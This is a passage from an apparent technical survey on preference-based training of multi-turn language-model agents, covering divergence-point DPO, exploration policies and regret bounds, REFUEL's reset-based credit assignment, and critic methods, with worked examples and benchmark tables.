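*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) instead compares actions at the point where two trajectories first differ. The researchers tried 16 training configurations on tau2-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. One improved results on airline, retail and banking tasks, and raised the share of retail tasks with every action correct from 41% to 46%. Another reduced the banking score to 0.01, and a third made the agent lose its ability to handle airline and retail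 tasks. A large gap in probability between preferred and rejected actions did not reliably identify a good model, because the preferred actions could still become less likely than they were under the reference model. Checking that they had become more likely was a better guide. The method used the benchmark's labels of correct actions to filter its training pairs, so the gains may not carry over to new tasks.

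Episode length can also cause problems for trajectory-level DPO. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) trained an agent to look up the rules that decide whether an insurer will approve a treatment. The training episodes had three to eight steps, but the tests allowed up to 20, and trajectory-level DPO did not generalise to the longer episodes. The researchers switched to comparing actions at the same step of a better and a worse episode.

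In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) match steps by similarity instead of by position. During training, their agent attempts each question several times. They score each attempt mainly on correctness, with small deductions for extra tool calls and steps, and pair the best attempt with the worst. They then match each state in the better attempt with a similar state in the worse one, preserving their order, and use DPO to compare the actions taken in each pair of matched states.

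Matching steps gives the learner many comparisons from one pair of trajectories, but the matched states usually have different histories. Their values do not cancel, so the loss in effect compares the advantages of the two actions. Yet the label comes from the final outcome. If the worse trajectory failed because of its last step, all its earlier steps are still labeled as worse, including any that were as good as the steps they were matched with.

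## Collecting new comparisons while learning

M-DPO fits a policy to whatever pairs of trajectories it receives. When comparisons are limited, those pairs need to include the kinds of trajectory that the best policy produces, which is harder in longer interactions. Suppose that success requires a good choice at each of five turns, and that the reference policy makes each good choice with probability 0.1. It then succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If a round of training raises each probability to 0.3, the new policy succeeds about once in 400 attempts, which gives about 240 times as many successes as the same number of attempts by the reference policy.

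New data help only if they add information the learner lacks. An assistant that has learned to answer immediately, without asking questions, collects no data on how users respond to questions, however many conversations it holds. An online learner therefore has to balance *exploitation* (acting on its current estimates) against *exploration* (trying things to improve those estimates).

### An algorithm with two policies

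Xiong and colleagues divide this work between two policies. The *main policy* $\pi_k$ is the best one according to the data available in round $k$. The *exploration policy* $\mu_k$ produces trajectories that should improve the estimates. Both start as the supervised model, and each round has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts. For each prompt, generate one trajectory with the main policy and one with the exploration policy, obtain a comparison, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
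2. Update the main policy. In the theoretical version, the learner fits a utility $\hat u$ and transitions $\hat T$ to all the data by maximum likelihood, then solves the backward-induction equations for them. In the practical version, it runs M-DPO or M-KTO.
3. Choose a new exploration policy, taking the main policy into account.
4. Set the reference for the next round, which can be fixed or moving.

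After $K$ rounds, the algorithm returns whichever main policy did best on held-out prompts.

The main policy already explores a little, because a Gibbs policy is random. But with utilities between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, it can make a turn up to about 22,000 times less likely than the reference does, so it may almost stop sampling a turn that looked bad in the early data.

### Choosing what to explore

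The theoretical exploration rule starts from the utilities and transitions that the data have not ruled out. These are the functions $\tilde u$ and $\tilde T$ whose likelihood is within a set margin of the best fit. The exploration policy is the one for which these possibilities differ most from the learner's estimates:

$$\mu_k=\arg\max_{\mu}\max_{\tilde u,\tilde T}\Big\{\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\tilde T}[\tilde u-\hat u]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k,\tilde T}[\tilde u-\hat u]}_{\text{doubt about utility}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\tilde T}[\hat L(\tau)]}_{\text{doubt about transitions}}\Big\}.$$

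The utility part subtracts the same quantity for the main policy because the learner can infer only differences in utility from comparisons. In the transition part, $\hat L$ is the luck term from earlier, computed with the learner's estimated values. Its average is zero if the estimated transitions are right. A positive average means users or tools might respond better than the learner expects.

In the subscription example at $\beta=1$, suppose that the learner's best estimates are all correct but two of them are uncertain. The utility of exact steps could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5, and the probability that the user names the service could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9. The main policy asks its question 53.7% of the time. The rule scores four candidates for the exploration policy as follows:

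| Candidate | Doubt about utility | Doubt about transitions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask, then give exact steps | 0.237 | 0.143 | 0.381 |
| Always ask, then give a vague reply | 0.213 | 0.143 | 0.356 |
| Always give general instructions | 0.213 | 0 | 0.213 |
| Copy the main policy | 0 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

The first candidate ranks highest because it tests both uncertain estimates as often as possible. The second is nearly as informative, although it treats users badly. The rule ranks candidates only by how informative they are, so it can choose a policy that performs poorly.

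For practical use, Xiong and colleagues list three substitutes that developers of chat models have used:

- **Older checkpoints.** Some of the trajectories come from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic did this for Claude.
- **Sampling temperature.** A higher temperature makes unlikely text more common. Meta tuned it for Llama 2 to balance variety against quality.
- **Best and worst of $n$.** The model produces several responses, and the training pair consists of the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked.

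All three make the compared trajectories more different, but none measures uncertainty. Choosing the best and worst may even select less informative comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison gives the most information about a utility gap when both sides are about equally likely to win, and the result of the best-worst pair is the easiest to predict. Such pairs still give DPO a clear update direction.

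The mathematics experiment departs further from the theory because it has no separate exploration policy. The researchers drew one successful and one failed attempt at random from the same pool, so both could come from the same model.

### What the regret bound says

Regret adds up how far the main policy falls short of the best policy in each round:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_k)\big].$$

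The exploration policy's losses do not count. This is reasonable if the exploratory conversations are with paid raters or simulated users, but less so if they are with real customers. Some other theorists instead average the losses of the two policies.

The theorem of Xiong and colleagues covers a fixed reference and one comparison per round. It assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and $B$, and that the true utility and transitions belong to known finite sets $\mathcal U$ and $\mathcal T$. It also assumes that the learner can compute the exact best policy for any utility and transitions. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and leaving out constant factors,

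$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\lesssim\frac{B}{\kappa}\sqrt{d_{\mathcal U}K\log\frac{|\mathcal U|K}{\delta}}+BH^2\,\xi_{\mathcal T}(K)-\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_h\,\|\,\pi_{k,h})\big].$$

(The printed theorem has $B^2H$ instead of $BH^2$ and leaves out the sum over rounds in the last term. The steps of the proof give the version here.)

The first term comes from learning the utility. The *Eluder coefficient* $d_{\mathcal U}$ measures how often a utility function that fits all earlier comparisons can still be badly wrong about the next one. For a utility that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the coefficient is roughly $d$.

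The factor $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible utility gaps, so $1/\kappa=2+e^B+e^{-B}$. It reflects how little a learner gains from comparisons that one trajectory almost always wins. For example, a trajectory with a five-unit advantage wins 99.3% of the time and one with a six-unit advantage wins 99.8%, so the learner needs many labels to tell the two gaps apart.

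| Largest utility gap $B$ | Win rate at that gap | $1/\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 |

Learning from long interactions can therefore require a very large number of comparisons. If every turn earns a reward between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two ten-turn trajectories can differ by up to 10. A utility that only records whether the final answer is correct has $B=1$ at any length. The bound is a worst case, since it applies the slope at the largest gap to every comparison.

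The second term comes from having to learn the transitions, which a bandit learner does not need to do. The function $\xi_{\mathcal T}(K)$ bounds the total error in predicting what users or tools will return. For many standard problem classes, it grows no faster than $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. The factor $H^2$ arises partly because an error at one turn also affects the predicted states at later turns. In chat, learning the transitions means modelling how users would respond to anything the assistant might say, including things it has rarely said. M-DPO does not need to learn the transitions when they are deterministic.

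The last term reduces the bound, and the proof does not use it again. Under the standard conditions on $\mathcal T$, regret therefore grows roughly as $\sqrt K$. Halving the average regret per round takes about four times as many comparisons.

The theorem shows how the difficulty scales, but a developer cannot use it to decide how many comparisons to collect. A utility model with seven billion 16-bit parameters has up to $e^{7.8\times10^{10}}$ possible settings. Even if $d_{\mathcal U}=1$ and we ignore constants, the first term stays above $B$ per round until the learner has made more than a trillion comparisons. A finer measure of complexity might give a much smaller number, since many parameter settings produce nearly the same utility.

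No one can run the theoretical algorithm on a language model either. Developers can approximate the maximum-likelihood step by training a reward model and a user simulator. Exact backward induction is impossible because there are too many histories, although M-DPO approximates its result when transitions are deterministic. The exploration rule is the hardest part because it requires searching jointly over all policies and all utility and transition models consistent with the data.

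### Exploration with less computation

Much of the other theory on trajectory comparisons faces the same obstacle. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) compares several earlier bounds. Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) studied the problem, sometimes called duelling reinforcement learning, with small finite sets of states, and Chen and colleagues (2022) allowed larger state spaces. Both bounds grow as $\sqrt K$, but both algorithms rely on optimism, which means choosing policies by how good or informative they might be. The optimisation this requires is intractable even for small finite sets of states.

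Wu and Sun (2023) replaced optimism with random noise. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use the same idea in an algorithm that needs only the ability to solve ordinary reinforcement learning problems. They assume that the utility is a weighted sum of known features. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate the weights from all earlier comparisons by logistic regression.
2. Draw a random set of weights centred on the estimate, with more spread in directions that the comparisons have tested less.
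3. Find a policy that does well under the random weights, using a standard method such as PPO.
4. Compare a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy.

A policy trained on slightly wrong weights tries actions that a policy trained on the best estimate would avoid. As comparisons accumulate, the spread of the weights shrinks and the policies stabilize. Setting the centre in step 2 to zero gives a pure-exploration version, which has a guarantee on the final policy rather than on regret.

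The learner does not have to model transitions explicitly, because the reinforcement learning step can interact with the environment directly. The regret bound counts only the compared pairs, not the other trajectories generated in step 3. The method therefore suits problems where labels are hard to obtain and trajectories are easy to simulate. A second version of the algorithm collects pairs in batches and asks for labels only on those that should reduce the uncertainty most. In the experiments, the method was competitive with reinforcement learning that receives the true reward, while using few preference labels.

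Their bound also depends less on $\kappa$, with a factor of $\sqrt{1/\kappa}$ instead of $1/\kappa$. The number of comparisons needed to reach a given average regret is proportional to the square of this factor, so at $B=5$ it is multiplied by about 150 instead of about 22,600.

Wu and Sun assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, point out that the number of features required can grow with the number of states, which for a language model would be the number of possible histories. They instead assume only that rewards and transitions are smooth in a certain sense. Their algorithm also explores with random noise and runs in polynomial time, but it can learn slowly. With a smoothness parameter $b$ above 1, its regret grows as $K$ to the power $1-\frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}$.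 For very smooth functions this approaches $\sqrt K$. At $b=2$ it is about $K^{0.917}$, and halving the average regret then takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons.

The table leaves out logarithms and some constants. It uses $d$ for the number of features and defines $\kappa$ over each paper's own range of utility gaps.

| Work | Setting | Regret after $K$ rounds | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
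| Pacchiano and colleagues | Small finite state sets | $(d/\kappa)\sqrt K$ | Intractable |
| Chen and colleagues | Linear transitions, linear preference model | $d\sqrt{HK}$ | Intractable |
| Wu and Sun | Linear rewards and transitions | $d^3\sqrt{K/\kappa}$ | Polynomial time |
| Xiong and colleagues | General utilities and transitions, KL penalty | $(B/\kappa)\sqrt{d_{\mathcal U}K}$ plus the cost of transitions | Search over all policies |
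| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Linear rewards, any transitions | $\sqrt{d^3K/\kappa}$ | Polynomial time, given a reinforcement learning solver |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | Smooth rewards and transitions | Between $\sqrt K$ and $K$ | Polynomial time |

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) showed more generally how to reduce learning from preferences to ordinary reinforcement learning. They bound the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy. The method in Agnihotri's thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), also explores at random, by drawing both a utility and a set of transitions from the learner's current beliefs. It can start from existing comparisons by raters of varying competence, and the thesis bounds the expected shortfall of the final policy.

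For language models, the most direct approach may be to build exploration into the loss. Exploratory preference optimisation, a 2024 method by Xie and colleagues, adds a term to DPO that lowers the probability of trajectories from a fixed sampling policy, such as the reference. The earlier formula for utility shows why this encourages exploration. With deterministic transitions, averaging it over reference trajectories gives

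$$V_1(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[u(\tau)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\rho_{\pi^*}(\tau)].$$

Comparisons do not determine the average utility, so the learner can hold it constant. A policy that gives reference trajectories lower probability then corresponds to a higher value for the prompt, and so to optimism about trajectories the learner has not tried. The ordinary DPO term keeps this optimism consistent with the comparisons already collected. The method needs no explicit confidence sets, but its derivation does not cover users who respond at random.

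### Labels from several imperfect sources

The bounds so far assume that all labels come from one consistent utility. Shi and colleagues allow $M$ sources, such as annotators and reward models, whose preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones. Each source's deviations can total at most $\omega$ over $K$ episodes. Each new trajectory is compared with one from a fixed reference policy. Using a fixed reference simplifies exploration, but comparisons become one-sided and less informative as the learner improves.

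Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$, and they prove that no algorithm can do better on the hardest problems, apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 episodes and four sources, the first term is 50, so more sources help when $\omega$ is well below 50 but hardly matter when it is well above. An $\omega$ of 50 allows an average deviation of half a percentage point per comparison. A persistent bias of five points would give $\omega=500$, and adding sources with the same bias would not reduce it.

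Their algorithm weights the comparisons to reduce the effect of imperfect labels. Pooling all labels as if they were unbiased gives regret of order $\omega\sqrt K$ on some problems. In the example with $\omega=50$, that is 5,000 instead of about 100.

### Can regret grow more slowly?

A lower limit of order $\sqrt K$ applies to learning without a KL penalty. With a fixed reference, small mistakes cost less. Since $Q_h-V_h=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at every turn, adding up the losses along a trajectory gives, for any policy $\pi$,

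$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|s_h)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s_h))\big].$$

When two Gibbs policies have slightly different scores, the KL divergence between them is proportional to the square of the difference. Suppose the assistant in the subscription example overestimates the Q-value of its question by 0.4 and otherwise acts optimally. It then asks 63.3% of the time instead of 53.7%, and loses 0.019. Halving the error to 0.2 cuts the loss to about a quarter, 0.005. Without a penalty, the learner picks the turn with the higher estimated Q-value, and if it picks the wrong one, it can lose as much as the error.

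If the squared error falls in proportion to $1/k$, so does the loss in round $k$, and total regret grows only as $\log K$. Over 10,000 rounds, the sum of $1/k$ is 9.8, while the sum of $1/\sqrt k$ is 198. Theorists have used this property to prove logarithmic regret for single replies.

The identity holds for any number of turns and for random transitions, so having many turns does not alone rule out logarithmic regret. But the estimates must improve at the required rate in the states the policy visits, which is harder when one label covers a whole trajectory and the learner must also estimate how users respond. The theorem of Xiong and colleagues does not benefit from this effect because its proof drops the KL term and bounds regret by the size of the errors, not their squares.

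A small $\beta$ also weakens the advantage, because for small errors the loss is roughly the variance of the error divided by $2\beta$. With a moving reference, the penalty fades over the rounds, so this argument for slower growth no longer applies.

### What the ablations found

Xiong and colleagues varied one part of their training at a time, using Gemma-1.1 7B and three iterations of M-DPO. The main version used a moving reference, $\beta=0.1$, and 30 attempts per problem from the current and previous models.

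| Version | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Main version | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Current model only | 83.1 | 49.5 |
| 12 attempts per problem | 83.5 | 51.2 |
| 6 attempts per problem | 82.0 | 49.2 |
| $\beta=0.01$ | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| Fixed reference | 79.9 | 48.0 |

Scores in the main version rose with each iteration, reaching 82.5 and 49.7 after the second. But each iteration also introduced 20,000 new problems. Isolating the benefit of online data would have required a version trained on all 60,000 problems with attempts from the supervised model alone. The single-reply experiments described earlier had a control closer to this.

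Attempts from the previous model seem to help by adding variety. Without them, the MATH score stopped improving in the third iteration. A training pair needs both a correct and an incorrect attempt, and the share of correct attempts had risen from 47% in the first iteration to 76% in the last. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, there is a 21% chance that 30 attempts will include no failure, and a 74% chance that six attempts will include none. The final gap of 1.7 points on MATH is about twice the standard error of one score, and the 0.8-point gap on GSM8K could easily be chance.

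More attempts also help with hard problems. In the first iteration, six attempts covered 60% of the problems, 12 covered 83% and 30 covered 92.5%. Going from six to 12 raised the final scores by 1.5 and 2.0 points. Going from 12 to 30 barely changed the scores, although it required 2.5 times as much generation.

The results for $\beta$ reflect the same need for variety. The smallest value gave the largest improvement in the first iteration but smaller gains later, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to the model's attempts having become too similar. The largest value limited the improvement in every iteration. A developer who tunes $\beta$ on a single iteration may therefore choose a value that is too low for several.

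Preference training also reached higher final scores when it started from a stronger model. Xiong and colleagues repeated the main version after one, two and three passes of supervised fine-tuning. The final scores were 80.6 and 46.7 after one pass, 82.4 and 49.8 after two, and 83.9 and 51.2 after three. The improvement over the supervised model was 5.1 to 7.1 points in every case, so exploration did not make up for a weaker starting model.

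The choice of reference made the largest difference. The fixed version, which the regret theorem covers, scored 4.0 points lower on GSM8K and 3.2 lower on MATH. Besides the reliable utility in mathematics, Xiong and colleagues suggest another reason for the gap, which is that preserving variety matters less when correct solutions are concentrated in a small part of what the model can write.

A weaker effective penalty cannot fully explain the difference. Three fully solved rounds with a moving reference divide the penalty weight by three, so moving references with $\beta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$ correspond to fixed weights of 0.167 and 0.033. A fixed reference with $\beta=0.1$ lies between them but scored below both. It also scored below the 81.5 and 49.1 that the main version reached after one iteration, when both versions still had the same reference. Some of these differences may be noise,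 and the training also departed from the theory in its labels and early stopping.

The fixed-reference version scored below unmasked DPO, which reached 81.7 and 48.9. Xiong and colleagues do not state which reference unmasked DPO used. In the instructions for their code, they describe the mask as the only change needed to turn ordinary DPO into the multi-turn method, which suggests that unmasked DPO also had a moving reference. If so, masking the interpreter's output accounts for the gaps of 2.2 and 2.3 points between unmasked DPO and the main version, and the choice of reference mattered more than masking in this experiment.

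## Estimating what each turn contributes to the outcome

When users reply at random, M-DPO favors turns that win most of their comparisons, even when other turns have a better average outcome. Other methods directly estimate how much a turn changes the expected final score, which requires separating its effect from those of other turns and chance.

A single score per conversation carries little information about its turns. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) analyzes how many trajectories a learner needs when its dataset is fixed. Each of $H$ turns earns a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and the learner sees one label per trajectory, which on average equals the total reward. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected total, the learner needs a number of trajectories proportional to $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, so doubling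 the number of turns multiplies the number of trajectories by 16. No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, even when transitions are deterministic. Bradley–Terry comparisons between trajectories lead to the same dependence on $H$. If a trajectory counts as a success only when every turn succeeds, the number of trajectories needed can grow as $2^H$.

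These limits apply to fixed datasets. An online learner can also return to an earlier state, try a different turn and see how the conversation ends.

### Two endings from one state

Gao and colleagues built their method, REFUEL (regressing the relative future), on such resets. In round $k$, the learner collects data with its current policy $\pi_k$ and then updates it:

1. The policy holds a conversation with a user simulator, starting from a sampled prompt.
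2. The learner picks one turn $h$ at random and resets the conversation to the state $s_h$ just before it.
3. The policy samples two alternative turns, $a_h$ and $a'_h$, in that state.
4. The policy and the simulator finish both conversations, and a reward model scores the results, $u(\tau)$ and $u(\tau')$.
5. The learner fits the next policy $\pi_{k+1}$ to many such pairs by regression.

The original conversation can supply one of the two endings, so only the other has to be generated separately. In the main experiment, conversations had one to five turns with equal probability. Generating a pair therefore took five assistant turns on average, compared with four for a method that resamples only the last turn.

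The regression comes from an update like those in earlier sections. Let $Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ be the expected final score if the assistant takes turn $a$ and then continues with $\pi_k$. The next policy should have high Q-values but stay close to the current policy, so in each state it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]-\frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot|s)\big).$$

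The solution is a Gibbs policy with $\pi_k$ as its reference:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s)=\frac{\pi_k(a|s)\,e^{\eta Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)}}{Z(s)}.$$

Taking logarithms and subtracting the result for one turn from the result for the other gives

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a'|s)}{\pi_k(a'|s)}\right]=Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)-Q^{\pi_k}(s,a').$$

As in DPO, the normalising constant $Z(s)$ cancels because both turns respond to the same history. Resetting the conversation makes it possible to sample such a pair at any point.

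The learner does not know the Q-values on the right, but the difference between the two final scores has the correct average. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the target, so the learner can regress on the observed scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REFUEL}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_h|s_h)}{\pi_k(a_h|s_h)}-\log\frac{\pi(a'_h|s_h)}{\pi_k(a'_h|s_h)}\right]-\big[u(\tau)-u(\tau')\big]\right)^2\right].$$

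REFUEL needs no critic to predict values, because the policy's own log-ratios represent the differences in Q-value.

In the answer-or-ask example, answering scores 1, while asking scores 4 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. When the two sampled turns differ, the target for asking is 3 a quarter of the time and −1 the rest of the time. Its average is $0.25\times3+0.75\times(-1)=0$, which is the true gap between the Q-values. REFUEL therefore correctly leaves the probability of asking at 20%, whereas M-DPO lowers it. If the good outcome scored 8 instead of 4, the average target would be 1, and REFUEL with $\eta=1$ would raise the probability of asking to 40.5%, which is optimal at $\beta=1$.

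REFUEL needs numerical scores to estimate what each turn contributes, because win rates don't measure how large an occasional gain is. But the scores can come from a reward model trained on comparisons, as long as the learner converts comparisons into utilities before averaging over the user's replies.

Estimates from single pairs are still noisy. The target in this example has a variance of 3, so it takes 300 pairs, each with one question and one answer, to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1. REFUEL samples only one pair in each of many states and relies on the language model to generalise across similar conversations.

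### Why one round is not enough

$Q^{\pi_k}$ reflects how the current policy will continue, including its mistakes. In the subscription example, the reference policy follows up its question with exact steps only half the time, so the question has a Q-value of 0.8, less than the 1 for general instructions. The first REFUEL update therefore makes the assistant ask less often. The same update improves the follow-up, and later updates reverse the error:

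| Update, with $\eta=1$ | Q-value of the question before the update | Probability of asking after it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.800 | 45.0% |
| Second | 1.409 | 55.2% |
| Third | 1.571 | 68.6% |
| Fourth | 1.596 | 79.8% |

The probability approaches 1 with further updates because REFUEL's reference moves. To limit the final distance from the original model, a developer has to subtract a penalty from the score, as Gao and colleagues did in one experiment.

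### What the guarantee covers

Gao and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, at least one of the policies from $K$ rounds satisfies

$$J(\pi^\dagger)-J(\pi_k)\le O\left(H\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}}+H\sqrt{C_sC_a\,\epsilon}\right),$$

where $J$ is the expected final score and $\pi^\dagger$ is any policy that the training data cover. The first term is the cost of having taken only $K$ steps. The second comes from errors in the regression. Here $\epsilon$ is the mean squared error in the predicted differences between Q-values, in the states and for the turns that the current policy produces.

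$C_s$ and $C_a$ measure coverage. $C_s$ is the largest ratio, over all states and rounds, between how often $\pi^\dagger$ reaches a state and how often $\pi_k$ does, and $C_a$ is the corresponding ratio for turns. They can be large in long conversations. Suppose that $\pi^\dagger$ is three times as likely as $\pi_k$ to make each of five good turns, and that the user's replies are fixed. Then $\pi^\dagger$ reaches the last state $3^4=81$ times as often, so $C_sC_a$ is $81\times 3=243$ and the regression term is $\sqrt{243}\approx 15.6$ times what it would be with perfect coverage.

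The proof bounds the average shortfall over all rounds, so a policy picked at random from those rounds meets the bound in expectation, but the theorem does not identify which one does. REFUEL also samples only from its current policy and does not explore strategically. If that policy almost never asks questions, the theorem provides no useful guarantee that REFUEL will match a policy that does.

The bound is also too loose to explain results from a few rounds. It assumes that the first policy gives every possible reply the same probability, which multiplies the first term by $\sqrt{\log Y}$, where $Y$ is the number of possible replies. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and replies of 1,024 tokens, $\log Y$ is about 12,000. For five turns and advantages between −1 and 1, the first term drops below 1 only after about 1.2 million rounds, while the main experiment ran two. Starting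 from a trained model makes the term smaller by replacing $\log Y$ with the KL divergence of $\pi^\dagger$ from that model, but two rounds are still far too few.

The theory shows an advantage to predicting differences. Suppose two turns both have a Q-value of 1, and the model can only make equal and opposite predictions for them. Its best prediction of the Q-values is 0 for both, with a squared error of 1 for each, but this correctly predicts that the difference between them is 0. In general, learning differences lets REFUEL ignore any part of the Q-value that depends only on the state, however complicated that part is.

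### REFUEL with a simulated user

For their main test, Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on conversations that began with prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks. Llama 3.1 70B played the user and wrote the next question after each reply. An existing reward model scored the finished conversations. For the evaluation, GPT-4 compared 500 five-turn dialogues from the trained model with dialogues from the original 8B model, judging them after each turn.

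The comparison methods used the DPO, REBEL and RLOO losses. REBEL, an earlier method from the same group, applies REFUEL's squared loss to single replies. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each reply's score with the average score of the other samples. Some versions trained on only the last turn of each conversation, and others trained on every turn. The earlier turns came either from the dataset or from conversations between the current policy and the simulated user. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons won.

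| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last turn, own histories | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL, last turn, dataset histories | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL, last turn, own histories | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, every turn, dataset histories | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
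| REFUEL, after two rounds | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no extra training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

REFUEL had the highest average win rate of the trained 8B models, 2.4 points above the best single-turn method. It was behind at the first turn, where REBEL with dataset histories won 60.0%, but slightly ahead at the fifth. The 70B model had a higher average than REFUEL but fell behind it at turns four and five.

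Many of these gaps could be due to chance. A win rate near 50% in 500 comparisons has a standard error of 2.2 points, so its 95% margin is about 4.4 points. That is more than REFUEL's 0.8-point lead over the best trained rival at turn five and its leads of 4.2 and 3.2 points over the 70B model. The margin for the difference between two win rates is about 6 points, although using the same prompts for both models probably reduces it. Averaging over five turns reduces the error less than averaging over five independent tests would, because the turns belong to the same dialogues.

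The pattern across methods is better evidence than any one gap. REFUEL is REBEL's loss applied to every turn with the policy's own histories, so four of the averages show the two changes separately:

| | Dataset histories | Own histories |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn only | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| Every turn | 54.2 | 56.6 |

Each change adds about 2.5 points, with or without the other. Both also helped when the researchers applied them separately to the DPO and RLOO versions.

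The gain from using the model's own histories could come partly from practice on longer conversations, as well as from the reduction in covariate shift that Gao and colleagues emphasise. About 54% of the training conversations built on dataset histories had a single turn, and only 3% had five. The versions that used the model's own histories had equal shares of all five lengths.

REFUEL's late-turn results are more notable because it trained on relatively few late turns. It drew a conversation length between one and five turns, then a turn within that length, so about 46% of its pairs concerned the first turn and only 4% the fifth. In last-turn training with own histories, 20% of pairs concerned the fifth turn, yet this method did no better than REFUEL on that turn. REFUEL may have improved the fifth turn partly by improving the earlier ones. In the example dialogues the researchers analysed,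 its replies built on earlier calculations, while the other methods' models tended to start again at each turn.

A second experiment took its questions from existing dialogues, in a fixed order, instead of using a simulated user. This setup tests whether a model can build on its own earlier replies. It cannot reward a useful clarifying question, because the next question is the same whatever the assistant says. GPT-4 again compared 500 dialogues with those of the original model.

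| Training | Anthropic dialogues | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL, last turn, dataset histories | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| REBEL, last turn, own histories | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| REBEL, every turn, dataset histories | 78.6 | 34.4 |
| REFUEL | 82.8 | 79.6 |

REFUEL's clearest result is its 6.2-point lead on UltraInteract, which exceeds the 95% margin of about 5 points for the difference. Its 2.6-point lead on the Anthropic dialogues is within that margin. Training every turn on dataset histories made the UltraInteract model worse than the original, so optimising later outcomes can reduce performance when the histories come from another model.

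### Other ways to assign credit

REFUEL estimates a turn's contribution by comparing two endings of the conversation that branch at that turn. Other methods predict the outcome, compare whole conversations, or ask a simulated user about each turn.

| Method | Feedback | Credit for a turn |
|---|---|---|
| REFUEL | Final scores | Difference between two endings from the same state |
| Critic | Final scores | Change in the predicted final score |
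| Multi-turn GRPO | Final scores | The whole conversation's score relative to its group |
| Implicit turn-wise rewards | Final scores | Log-ratio of a second model that learns to predict outcomes |
| Reverse-turn policy optimisation | Final scores | Score relative to other endings from the same state, last turn first |
| Expectation-confirmation preference optimisation | Comparisons | Preference for a rewritten reply over the original |

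The first five can use a reward model that learned from comparisons, but their own updates take scores as input.

A critic predicts the final score from the conversation so far. The credit for a turn is the change in this prediction from before the turn to after the user's reply. In the answer-or-ask example, an accurate critic predicts 1 before a question and 4 or 0 after the reply, which gives the same credits of 3 and −1 as paired endings. A critic is more useful in longer conversations because its prediction averages over later events, so chance events in the fourth turn no longer affect the credit for the first. However, a critic requires memory for another large network, which is why Gao and colleagues left PPO out of their comparison, and it biases the credits when it predicts badly.

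Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, compared PPO, which uses a critic, with methods that don't. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using a 14-billion-parameter model to simulate the user. In maths tutoring, the user revealed a problem bit by bit. In document writing, the user had a target document, and BLEU measured how closely the finished text matched it. In medical consultations, a judge scored the diagnosis. Higher scores are better on all three tasks.

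| Training | Maths accuracy | Document overlap | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| PPO with a critic | 26.8 | 40.6 | 58.4 |
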